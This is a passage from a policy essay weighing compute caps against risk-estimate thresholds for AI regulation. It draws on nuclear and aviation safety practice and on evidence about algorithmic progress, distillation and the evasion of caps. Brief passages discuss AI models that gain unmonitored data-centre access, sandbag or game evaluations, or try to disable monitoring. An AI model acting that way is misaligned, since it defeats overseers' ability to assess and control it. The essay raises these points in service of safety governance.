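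But the ceiling is meant to slow companies down, and a longer transition gives the risk more months to accumulate. If the transition took 30 months and all three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling, the total risk would be about 60 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total only if the regulator also limits the number of months or lowers the ceiling over time. Lifland and colleagues would allow more risk in some months than in others, since they expect the early stages to be safer than the later ones.

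Getting the estimated risk down to even 1 percent might be very hard. To convince the assessors, a company might need a plan for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and another for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to its data centre. The assessors would also need confidence that managers would follow those plans under pressure. A compute limit doesn't give companies a reason to make such preparations.

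The proposal's reliance on judgment creates its main weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to everyone. Monthly estimates might miss slower dangers, such as a rival stealing a company's models, and give companies little reason to fund long-term safety research. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if governments can run it well, but they would start with simpler limits because risk-based governance needs competent assessors and more time to prepare.

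### False precision

Critics can object that nobody knows enough to justify a figure such as 1 percent a month. A table of probabilities may look rigorous even when most of its entries are guesses. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative models, warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

Defenders of risk estimates can reply that a fixed cap also rests on a guess about risk, but an unstated one. MIRI admits that its cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. Someone who prefers 10^27 is accepting a different gamble, and neither side has to say how likely its cap is to fail. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, usually without saying so.

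Stating a risk estimate lets other people correct it by changing its inputs, which they can't do with a compute cap. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers so that experts can find exactly where they disagree, and Righetti's model is available as an online calculator in which readers can replace any input with their own. Someone who thinks Righetti overestimates how many people would attempt an attack can change that number and see how much the result changes.

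Both kinds of rule depend on judgment, as the reply shows, but a compute cap is more precise in use. An inspector can tell whether a training run is just under or just over the cap. Righetti's model gives a plausible range of 0.15 to 13 percent, and with a range that wide, no assessor can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.9 percent from one of 1.1 percent. A risk threshold therefore has to specify which part of the range to compare with the limit. If the limit were 2 percent a year, a regulator who used Righetti's central estimate would allow the AI without further safeguards, while one who used the top of the range would require the developer to cut the risk by more than a factor of six.

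## The case for combining the two

A compute cap is easy to check but does not reflect what a model can do or who will use it. A risk estimate reflects both but can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Because their weaknesses differ, several writers would combine them in one of two ways. In the first, compute determines which models evaluators examine, and the evaluators' findings determine what the developer may do. In the second, the developer must meet a risk limit and also stay under a fixed compute cap, which applies however low the estimated risk is.

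### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for the filter. Most AI models couldn't cause large-scale harm, so a regulator needs a cheap way to find the few that might, ideally before training begins. Capability tests and risk estimates come too late for that, but a compute figure is available in time, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing code or data. Training also costs more as compute rises, so the filter mostly spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024.

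Combining the two lets regulators match each duty to how well its trigger measures risk. Compute is a crude guide to risk, so crossing the compute threshold should bring light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions could start automatically at the threshold, but the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. European law already treats online platforms similarly. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks, although its size doesn't show that it is harmful.

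Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that without a compute threshold as a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which many startups couldn't afford. But a threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. The article suggests also covering any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Somebody would have to test the smaller models to find the ones that match, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

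Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger source of capability, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed, so this advice is out of date.

### A cap that no estimate can override

The table compares a filter at 10^26 FLOP with an arrangement that has a cap at 10^27 FLOP and tests for every model below it.

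| Model | Filter, then tests | Tests for all, plus a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives expert-level help with a weapon | Released untested | Tested and held back |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, tests find no danger | Released after tests | Released after tests |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP, tests would find no danger | Released after tests | Never trained |

A filter lets a model go ahead if it is small or does well in tests, while a cap used as an outer bound requires both. Suppose again that estimates may be too low by a factor of k, so that a risk threshold T allows a real risk of up to k × T. Let D be the greatest real danger that anyone could create within the cap. Under the outer bound, the real risk can't exceed the smaller of k × T and D, so the arrangement works if either part does. Under the filter, both parts have to work, because the tests don't apply to small models and the cap doesn't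 apply to large ones.

In the earlier example, the acceptable risk was 0.1 percent a year and the threshold T was 0.01 percent. If estimates turn out to be thirty times too low instead of ten, the threshold alone would permit a risk of 0.3 percent. But if the cap keeps the risk to 0.08 percent, it stays within the acceptable level.

The protection is weaker if both parts tend to fail together. If the threshold has a 20 percent chance of failing and the cap 30 percent, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 6 percent of the time. If the cap fails whenever the threshold does, that rises to 20 percent. Reactor engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when one flood disables a pump and its backup. In AI, an unnoticed advance in training methods could cause both to fail by making runs below the cap more dangerous and misleading assessors whose experience came from older models.

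An outer bound also forbids everything that either rule would forbid, including large models that are harmless. Several proposed treaties include such a bound despite this drawback. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, for instance, both combine licensing with a ban.

### How nuclear regulators use both

Nuclear regulation is the usual model for combining fixed requirements with probabilities. In deterministic safety analysis, engineers assume a particular accident has happened and show that the plant would survive it under pessimistic assumptions. The plant passes or fails, and engineers don't have to estimate how likely the accident is.

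The standard example is a loss of coolant, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires American operators to analyse breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe. The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the core must stay in a shape that water can cool. According to Touzet and colleagues, the analysis must also assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An operator can't avoid these requirements by arguing that large pipes almost never break.

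Probabilistic safety analysis starts from as many accidents as analysts can think of and estimates how often each would occur. Like the AI scenarios described earlier, the analysis can work forwards from a fault, using an event tree, or backwards from a system's failure, using a fault tree. To use invented numbers, if a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, core damage from this sequence has a frequency of 10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7 a year. If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and cooling then fails one time in 1,000, the frequency is 10^-6 a year. The small break contributes ten times as much risk, even though cooling is less likely to fail after it.

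The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first to apply probabilistic risk methods systematically to nuclear plants. In *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) draw from it the general lesson that regulators who work from a fixed list of accidents may overlook some important ones and devote too many resources to others.

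The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the case for probabilistic analysis. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Such combinations of equipment failure and human error had been hard to foresee with deterministic analysis, but event trees and fault trees were well suited to them. Until then, American regulators had used probabilities only for special questions such as floods and aircraft crashes. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using probabilities more widely.

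Regulators still kept the fixed requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) describes probabilities as a complement to the deterministic approach. One reason to keep both is that nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. Smith and colleagues note that the 1975 study left out some fairly important things.

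Aviation regulators also combine a fixed requirement with a probabilistic target. Besides meeting the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a manufacturer has to demonstrate that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Suppose a manufacturer believed that each of an aircraft's two engines failed once in a million hours, and that a failure would be fatal only during one particular second of a one-hour flight. The chance of disaster would be 2 × 10^-6 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.6 in a billion, so on those figures the aircraft would meet the target even if every engine failure in that second caused a crash. The climb requirement rules out such an aircraft, so passengers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's failure rate being right.

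### Why sabotage gets fixed requirements

American nuclear regulators left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the probabilistic safety goals they adopted in the 1980s because they saw no basis for measuring those risks. They rely instead on fixed security requirements, under which a plant must be able to withstand a specified kind of attack, however unlikely anyone thinks it is.

Smith and colleagues compare attacks with earthquakes, whose frequency is also uncertain. Unlike earthquakes, attackers respond to what engineers build, and their motives change with events, so an estimate made this year may be wrong next year. Norman Rasmussen, who had led the 1975 study, considered a proposal to extend its methods to sabotage and concluded that they couldn't quantify that risk. A federal court later upheld the regulators' view that risk assessment offered no meaningful way to measure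 the risk of sabotage, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*.

One alternative is to rank possible attacks by difficulty and potential damage, without estimating how likely they are. If one attack is both easier and more damaging than another, guarding against the harder, less damaging one achieves little, because an informed attacker wouldn't choose it.

The nuclear argument applies almost unchanged to rare, deliberate catastrophes caused by misusing AI, but less well to frequent misuse such as ransomware. Ransomware gangs adapt too, but they attack so often that analysts can compare a risk model's results with a year of recorded payments. Biological attacks are too rare for such a check. Righetti's risk model of them needs a figure for the share of capable people who would attempt an attack in a given year, which is the kind of number Rasmussen distrusted.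 Attackers can also switch AI models, so if one company's safeguards halve the misuse of its own model, some of the people it stops may succeed with a competitor's.

The case for combining compute limits with risk estimates is stronger still for an AI that acts strategically, meaning one that pursues its own aims and takes into account that people are watching. Risk estimates depend on tests, and such a model could behave well during them or deliberately perform badly. Touzet and colleagues expect risk modelling to become less useful if models routinely do this, and suspect it will happen at about the capability level where fixed safeguards become necessary. A count of training operations doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves, so the model can't distort it in this way.

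However, this argument supports fixed requirements in general, and a compute cap is only one of them. The closest parallel to reactor security would be a requirement on defences. For example, a company might have to show that its monitoring would catch a model of specified ability trying to disable it. Evaluators could rehearse such an attempt, much as guards rehearse an attack. The rehearsal would be reassuring only if the real model were no more capable than the specified one, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A cap could help by keeping new models closer to those that evaluators have rehearsed against.

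### The missing physics

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilities. The proportions vary widely. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, accepts only verifiable evidence, so it doesn't use probabilistic assessments for certification. But submarine analysts have used them for new hazards with no test record, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

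Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both approaches. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof of safety against them. Probabilistic models would cover the wider range of risks.

Zero risk is too strict a standard if taken literally, since even nuclear regulators don't insist on it. American regulators leave rupture of the reactor vessel out of their rules because they consider it too improbable. European regulators seek the "practical elimination" of large radioactive releases. They prefer designs that make a release physically impossible but also accept a demonstration, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

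The main difficulty is that nobody can yet supply the proof for AI. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will heat up because they know the physics and designed the parts, but AI developers don't fully understand the internal workings of the models they train. General-purpose models have so many uses that analysts can't list every accident to test. A model may also find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that can be proved safe. They don't suggest a compute cap as a substitute, so supporters of a cap have to make that case themselves.

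A compute cap resembles nuclear regulators' 2,200 °F limit because both are proxies that an inspector can check. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for a core that water can still cool. Decades of experiments support those limits, and engineers are still examining them because companies now want to use nuclear fuel for longer, and such fuel may break up and scatter in an accident. No comparable experiments connect 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to a model that people can control, so staying under a cap limits the computation that goes into a model but does not show how the model will behave.

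The rules on where to build reactors may be a closer parallel. American regulators have long preferred sites where few people live. Distance reduces the number of people in danger if the engineers are wrong, though it doesn't make a reactor less likely to fail. A compute cap is similarly meant to limit the damage when other judgments are wrong. It is less dependable than distance because developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, while a remote site stays remote unless people move there.

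### Where company capability thresholds fit

Capability thresholds fall between a compute count and a full risk estimate. In a combined system, they could work like the named accidents in reactor regulation, with a level set in advance and a yes-or-no result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a METR review of twelve companies' safety policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

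The companies wrote these thresholds themselves. Özcan observes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. The companies' definitions therefore differ, for example in their thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Company and framework date | When a model crosses the threshold |
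|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | It can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

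Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's two thresholds are based on what the model can do. A model that can automate a whole attack, but that the developer sells only to a few vetted security firms, would cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but might add too little harm to cross Google DeepMind's. A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about, but the company has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they could do without the model. An outsider can test a capability more directly. Anthropic had earlier written that the right threshold for cyberattacks wasn't clear, and in 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, although it still tests for these abilities.

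If each company can choose its own definition, the thresholds can't serve as a common fixed test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes shared minimums, which companies could exceed. For cyberattacks, it converts the companies' wording into expected harm per year, using values chosen for illustration. For biological attacks, it finds too little evidence to set any number. For automated AI research, it would set the threshold at a measurable break from the previous pace of AI progress, which it considers compatible with all three companies' wording.

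### Whether one rule always does the work

A sceptic can object that only one rule in a combined system ever constrains developers, while the other takes resources to run and is redundant. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the permitted models may be too weak for a risk threshold ever to stop one. Assessors may halt a dangerous project long before it reaches a cap of 10^27.

It may well be true that only one of the two rules is active at any given moment, but the idle rule is useful when the active one turns out to be wrong. American nuclear regulators once relied on a fixed list of accidents that didn't include a total loss of alternating-current power, or a failure to shut the reactor down when something else went wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that regulators added requirements for both after operating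 experience revealed the risk. In the invented aviation example, the fixed requirement stopped a bad design that the estimate would have let through.

A more serious worry is that risk estimates will gradually come to determine the fixed rule. The loss-of-coolant rule already requires a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within its limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed a voluntary alternative to the loss-of-coolant analysis that drew on risk estimates. The commission's July 2026 proposal goes much further. Draft guidance would use the frequency of the initial fault to help decide which accidents need the strictest treatment, and companies could propose risk-based criteria in place of existing fixed ones. In *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing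 in Decades* (2026), the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

Nuclear regulators can base such frequencies on decades of operating records. AI regulators have no such records, but they would face the same pressure. A company with a low risk estimate would ask for an exemption from the cap, and if the regulator agreed, that company would in effect face only a risk threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this kind of flexibility, since in their system good test results can remove a precaution.

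If a compute cap is to serve as an outer bound, regulators should be able to use risk estimates to stop a training run below the cap or to lower the cap, but not to exempt a particular developer. Raising the cap would require a general decision, based on evidence from someone other than the companies that would benefit. This rule would sometimes block a valuable model that was safe. MIRI's draft treaty is less strict, because its technical body could grant exceptions to the cap.

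## When a compute limit stops tracking the danger

A compute cap can serve as an outer bound only while every model that someone can train under it is safe and stays safe through whatever the rules still allow afterwards, such as fine-tuning or longer reasoning. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds the practical condition that training a dangerous model must take a cluster large enough for inspectors to find and watch. Barnett works at MIRI and supports a cap, but much of the paper describes how governments could lose the ability to enforce one.

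Some problems make one kind of cap ineffective but not another. MIRI's draft treaty caps the compute used in a single training run. A cap on a developer's total would cover all its training and experiments over, say, a year. A developer that trains a smaller final model but runs many more experiments beforehand could stay under the first cap and still exceed the second.

### How long a cap lasts

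Algorithmic progress erodes both kinds of cap, because better methods and data let a developer get more from the same compute. Suppose training a dangerous model takes N FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor g every year. After t years it is N ÷ g^t. The model fits under a cap C once that figure has fallen to C, which happens after

t = log(N ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

If N is 10^27 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, training methods have to become a thousand times more efficient before the dangerous model can be trained within the cap. The table shows how many years that takes, and how many years it takes for smaller gaps.

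| Yearly improvement (g) | N is 10 times the cap | N is 100 times the cap | N is 1,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20 | 9 months | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Setting the cap ten times lower adds about two years if g is 3, but only seven months if g is 60. Nobody knows N, and estimates of g vary almost as widely as the values in the table.

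### Why estimates of g differ so much

Barnett gives a published range of 3 to 60 for g. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the range runs from about 1.1 to 300 once it includes each estimate's margin of error. The range is so wide mainly because data is scarce. To measure g, researchers need the training compute, ability and release date of many models, but companies often keep the compute secret. Benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models over longer periods.

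The estimates also cover different things. The familiar figure of 3, which MIRI uses, comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and arrived at a central estimate of 6. They assumed that

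capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly improvement is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. However, their value of k came from only 12 models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone gives a g of 4, while the third gives 20. If k is small, compute explains less of the progress, so the calculation credits more of it to better methods. Across the three generations, the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

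The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which more directly tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and a weighted average across levels gave about 60-fold. Rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which shows how easily one or two models can distort the result. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month for a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 240 million-fold.

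One commenter objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average was 44, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's estimate is 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. On Epoch AI's range, a cap with a thousandfold margin would last between 1.8 and 10 years.

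Estimates of how much better methods contribute to progress also depend on the level of ability researchers choose to track. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly followers reproduce an ability that another developer already has. Followers know the ability is possible, and they can often train on the leading model's answers. If a cap took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model, followers would have no such model to copy, so the figure of 60 would probably be too high. We would instead need to know how fast the best models improve when compute stays constant, which is harder to measure because no leading developer has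 held its compute constant.

Finally, g may depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' 2024 work implied that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the remaining gain they could trace came from improvements that help more as compute grows. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older language model design, to transformers, which developers use today. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16.

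Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a g of about 2.2 for runs of 10^23 FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that figure depends on extending the trend across a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Patel and Han tested pretraining methods, also on small models, and found a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Low estimates come mostly from controlled experiments on small models, and high ones from comparing finished products. The finished products also benefit from later training and from data written by stronger models, which pretraining experiments mostly leave out.

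### Reinforcement learning

In late 2024, OpenAI and others found much better ways to use reinforcement learning, which until then had accounted for little of a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

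If a cap counted only pretraining, its margin would shrink tenfold in this case. Counting every stage, as MIRI's draft does, is better accounting but doesn't restore the margin, since the total still falls from $202 million to $22 million. The gain also shows up in overall capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Such training is also why models with equal pretraining loss can differ so much in ability.

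A cap on a developer's total compute works better here. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more compute overall because OpenAI ran so many experiments. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A cap on single training runs set just below GPT-4.5's would have allowed GPT-5, while a cap on OpenAI's total compute at its 2024 level would have restricted the work that produced it.

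Reinforcement learning can't keep growing while using so little compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that developers expected its rapid growth to reach the limits of their data centres within one or two years. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a cap that counts all training compute will restrict it too.

### More computation at inference

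Longer reasoning and repeated attempts also reduce a compute cap's safety margin. If each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are useful when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by testing whether attack software breaks in.

Such attempts take very little compute compared with training. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so the ten-billion-parameter model that would just fit under MIRI's ban would need about 6 × 10^16 FLOP for 300 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At the speed assumed earlier, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do that in about ten seconds, though generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Scher mentions research in which language models produced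 working software exploits for about $24 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten every year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold drop.

Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. These numbers are illustrative, and the true ratio surely varies by task. If g is 10, a hundredfold loss of margin would shorten the time a cap remains useful by two years. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews in Europe, the United States and Britain includes inference compute.

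Inference undermines a cap on a single training run because it happens after training. It can also undermine a cap on the developer's total compute, even one that counts inference, because customers who have the model's parameters can supply the extra computation themselves. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result took an enormous amount of inference, only large clusters could produce it, and inspectors would already be watching those. That monitoring would help with tasks that need many millions of attempts, but not with those that need a few hundred.

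### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated methods of this kind, which help make up for American limits on chip sales.

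The savings depend on how much of the teacher's ability the developer wants. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports savings of more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test, but its guess for a broad range of abilities is less than tenfold. The student also has to be large enough to perform well. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on a competition mathematics test. Its students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 percent.

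Distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP that anyone could use without permission under MIRI's draft. This leaves out the compute used to train R1 and pretrain the student, but anyone can download both R1 and the student's base model.

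A cap on the compute for one training run therefore fails whenever a strong teacher model is available. A cap on a developer's total compute works if the developer trained the teacher in the same period, because the total includes both models, but it fails if the teacher belongs to somebody else.

Reusing a published model causes a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anyone can continue training such a model. If ten companies each added 9 × 10^23 FLOP in turn, the model would have received 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, although no company had exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP, either on a single run or on its total training. Regulators can prevent this by adding up all the training a model has received, whoever did it. This doesn't work for changes that take little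 compute. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous in practice without bringing it near any limit.

### Small clusters and specialised models

Developers can also spread a training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. Inspectors can then no longer see who is breaking the cap, though it may still be at the right level, since a dangerous model needs no less compute than before. Sixty unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. If they lost no time exchanging data, they could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Real clusters would lose some time, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups were still publishing more efficient ways to coordinate them in 2026.

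Algorithmic progress also makes training runs easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at a g of 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. The accuracy falls when developers split training across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work. Splitting a run lets developers evade both kinds of cap, because a regulator can't count compute it doesn't know about.

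Specialised models are a different problem, because one narrow ability may be enough to cause a disaster. A model that helps design viruses doesn't need to write essays or software, so it may need far less training than a general-purpose model with the same biological skill. President Biden's revoked executive order allowed for this by setting the reporting trigger at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure. The distillation results also suggest that narrow abilities can take less training, since the savings were much larger on one mathematics test than across many subjects.

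Both kinds of cap can miss such a model. A regulator could set a separate, lower limit for sensitive kinds of data, but would again have to choose the number without knowing where danger begins. A lower limit would also restrict the medical research that the exceptions in MIRI's draft are meant to protect.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made many of these points in 2024. In Ansari's summary, Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted because they don't account for improvements at inference and rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Hooker also argued that risk doesn't rise steadily with compute.

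Reasoning models soon supported the argument about inference. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and by August 2025 its new flagship had used less training compute than the previous one. The models trained with the most compute have also often not been the best. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which didn't clearly outperform rivals trained with much less.

Other evidence suggests that compute still matters a good deal. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't make up the difference through new ideas, copying and distillation. Most important innovations, including transformers and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

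These problems are worse for a trigger, which has to sort individual models, than for a cap. A cap's supporters need only show that dangerous models take a lot of compute, and that they can keep the limit below that amount as the amount falls.

### Lowering the cap

A regulator has to divide a cap by g every year to keep the cap's margin constant. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest could adjust the cap to match measured progress, so it wouldn't need to know g in advance.

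A falling cap soon reaches amounts of compute that unmonitored hardware can supply. At a g of 10, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to drop to 10^22 after two years. Sixteen unregistered H100s can perform that much training in 18 days, and about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. They could train a dangerous model that needs 10^27 FLOP today after 3.7 years, while the same model would fit under a fixed cap of 10^24 after three. So lowering the cap adds only eight months unless governments also start registering smaller clusters. At a g of 3, it adds about 17 months. Barnett expects that compute limits would stop working altogether if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

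Lowering the cap also doesn't affect models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Barnett adds that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage, and that no government can currently prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. The panel therefore has to lower the cap before anyone trains a dangerous model, relying on tests of weaker models.

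### Restricting research

If methods improve more slowly, the cap lasts longer. Cutting g, the factor by which methods improve each year, from 10 to 3 would extend the life of a cap with a thousandfold margin from 3 years to 6.3. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

Few people can currently advance frontier AI, so a government could keep track of them and interview them regularly. A country would also find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Rules aimed at people would also become much less effective as AI takes over more of the research. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions can't recover the margin a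 cap has already lost.

Companies already slow the spread of methods by keeping them secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this secrecy could delay developers with little compute, but that they would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely.

### Stopping distillation at the source

Defenders of a cap can also reply that distillation needs a larger model to exist first. Epoch AI agrees that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't by itself take developers beyond the best model anyone has trained. If a worldwide cap took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model, distillation could spread only safe abilities.

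This is a good reply if every country obeys the cap. But if one country stays outside it and trains a large model, or the technical body exempts one, other developers can distill that model by training their own on its outputs. Its owner can restrict access, which seems to have some effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and names a crackdown on distillation as one cause, along with export controls on chips. Because these measures coincided, it's hard to tell how much of the delay each one explains.

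### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

One reply is that a cap might reduce g. If the main improvements help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then much of what looks like progress in methods comes from using more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, g might be closer to 2.2 than to 10, and a cap with a thousandfold margin would last 8.6 years instead of three. A cap would also prevent developers from testing whether new methods work at large scale.

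The evidence linking progress in methods to compute is thin. Gundlach and colleagues used very small models and mostly studied changes in model design, while Epoch AI thinks better data explains most of the recent gains. Epoch AI adds that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes the link in its model, so its results can't confirm it.

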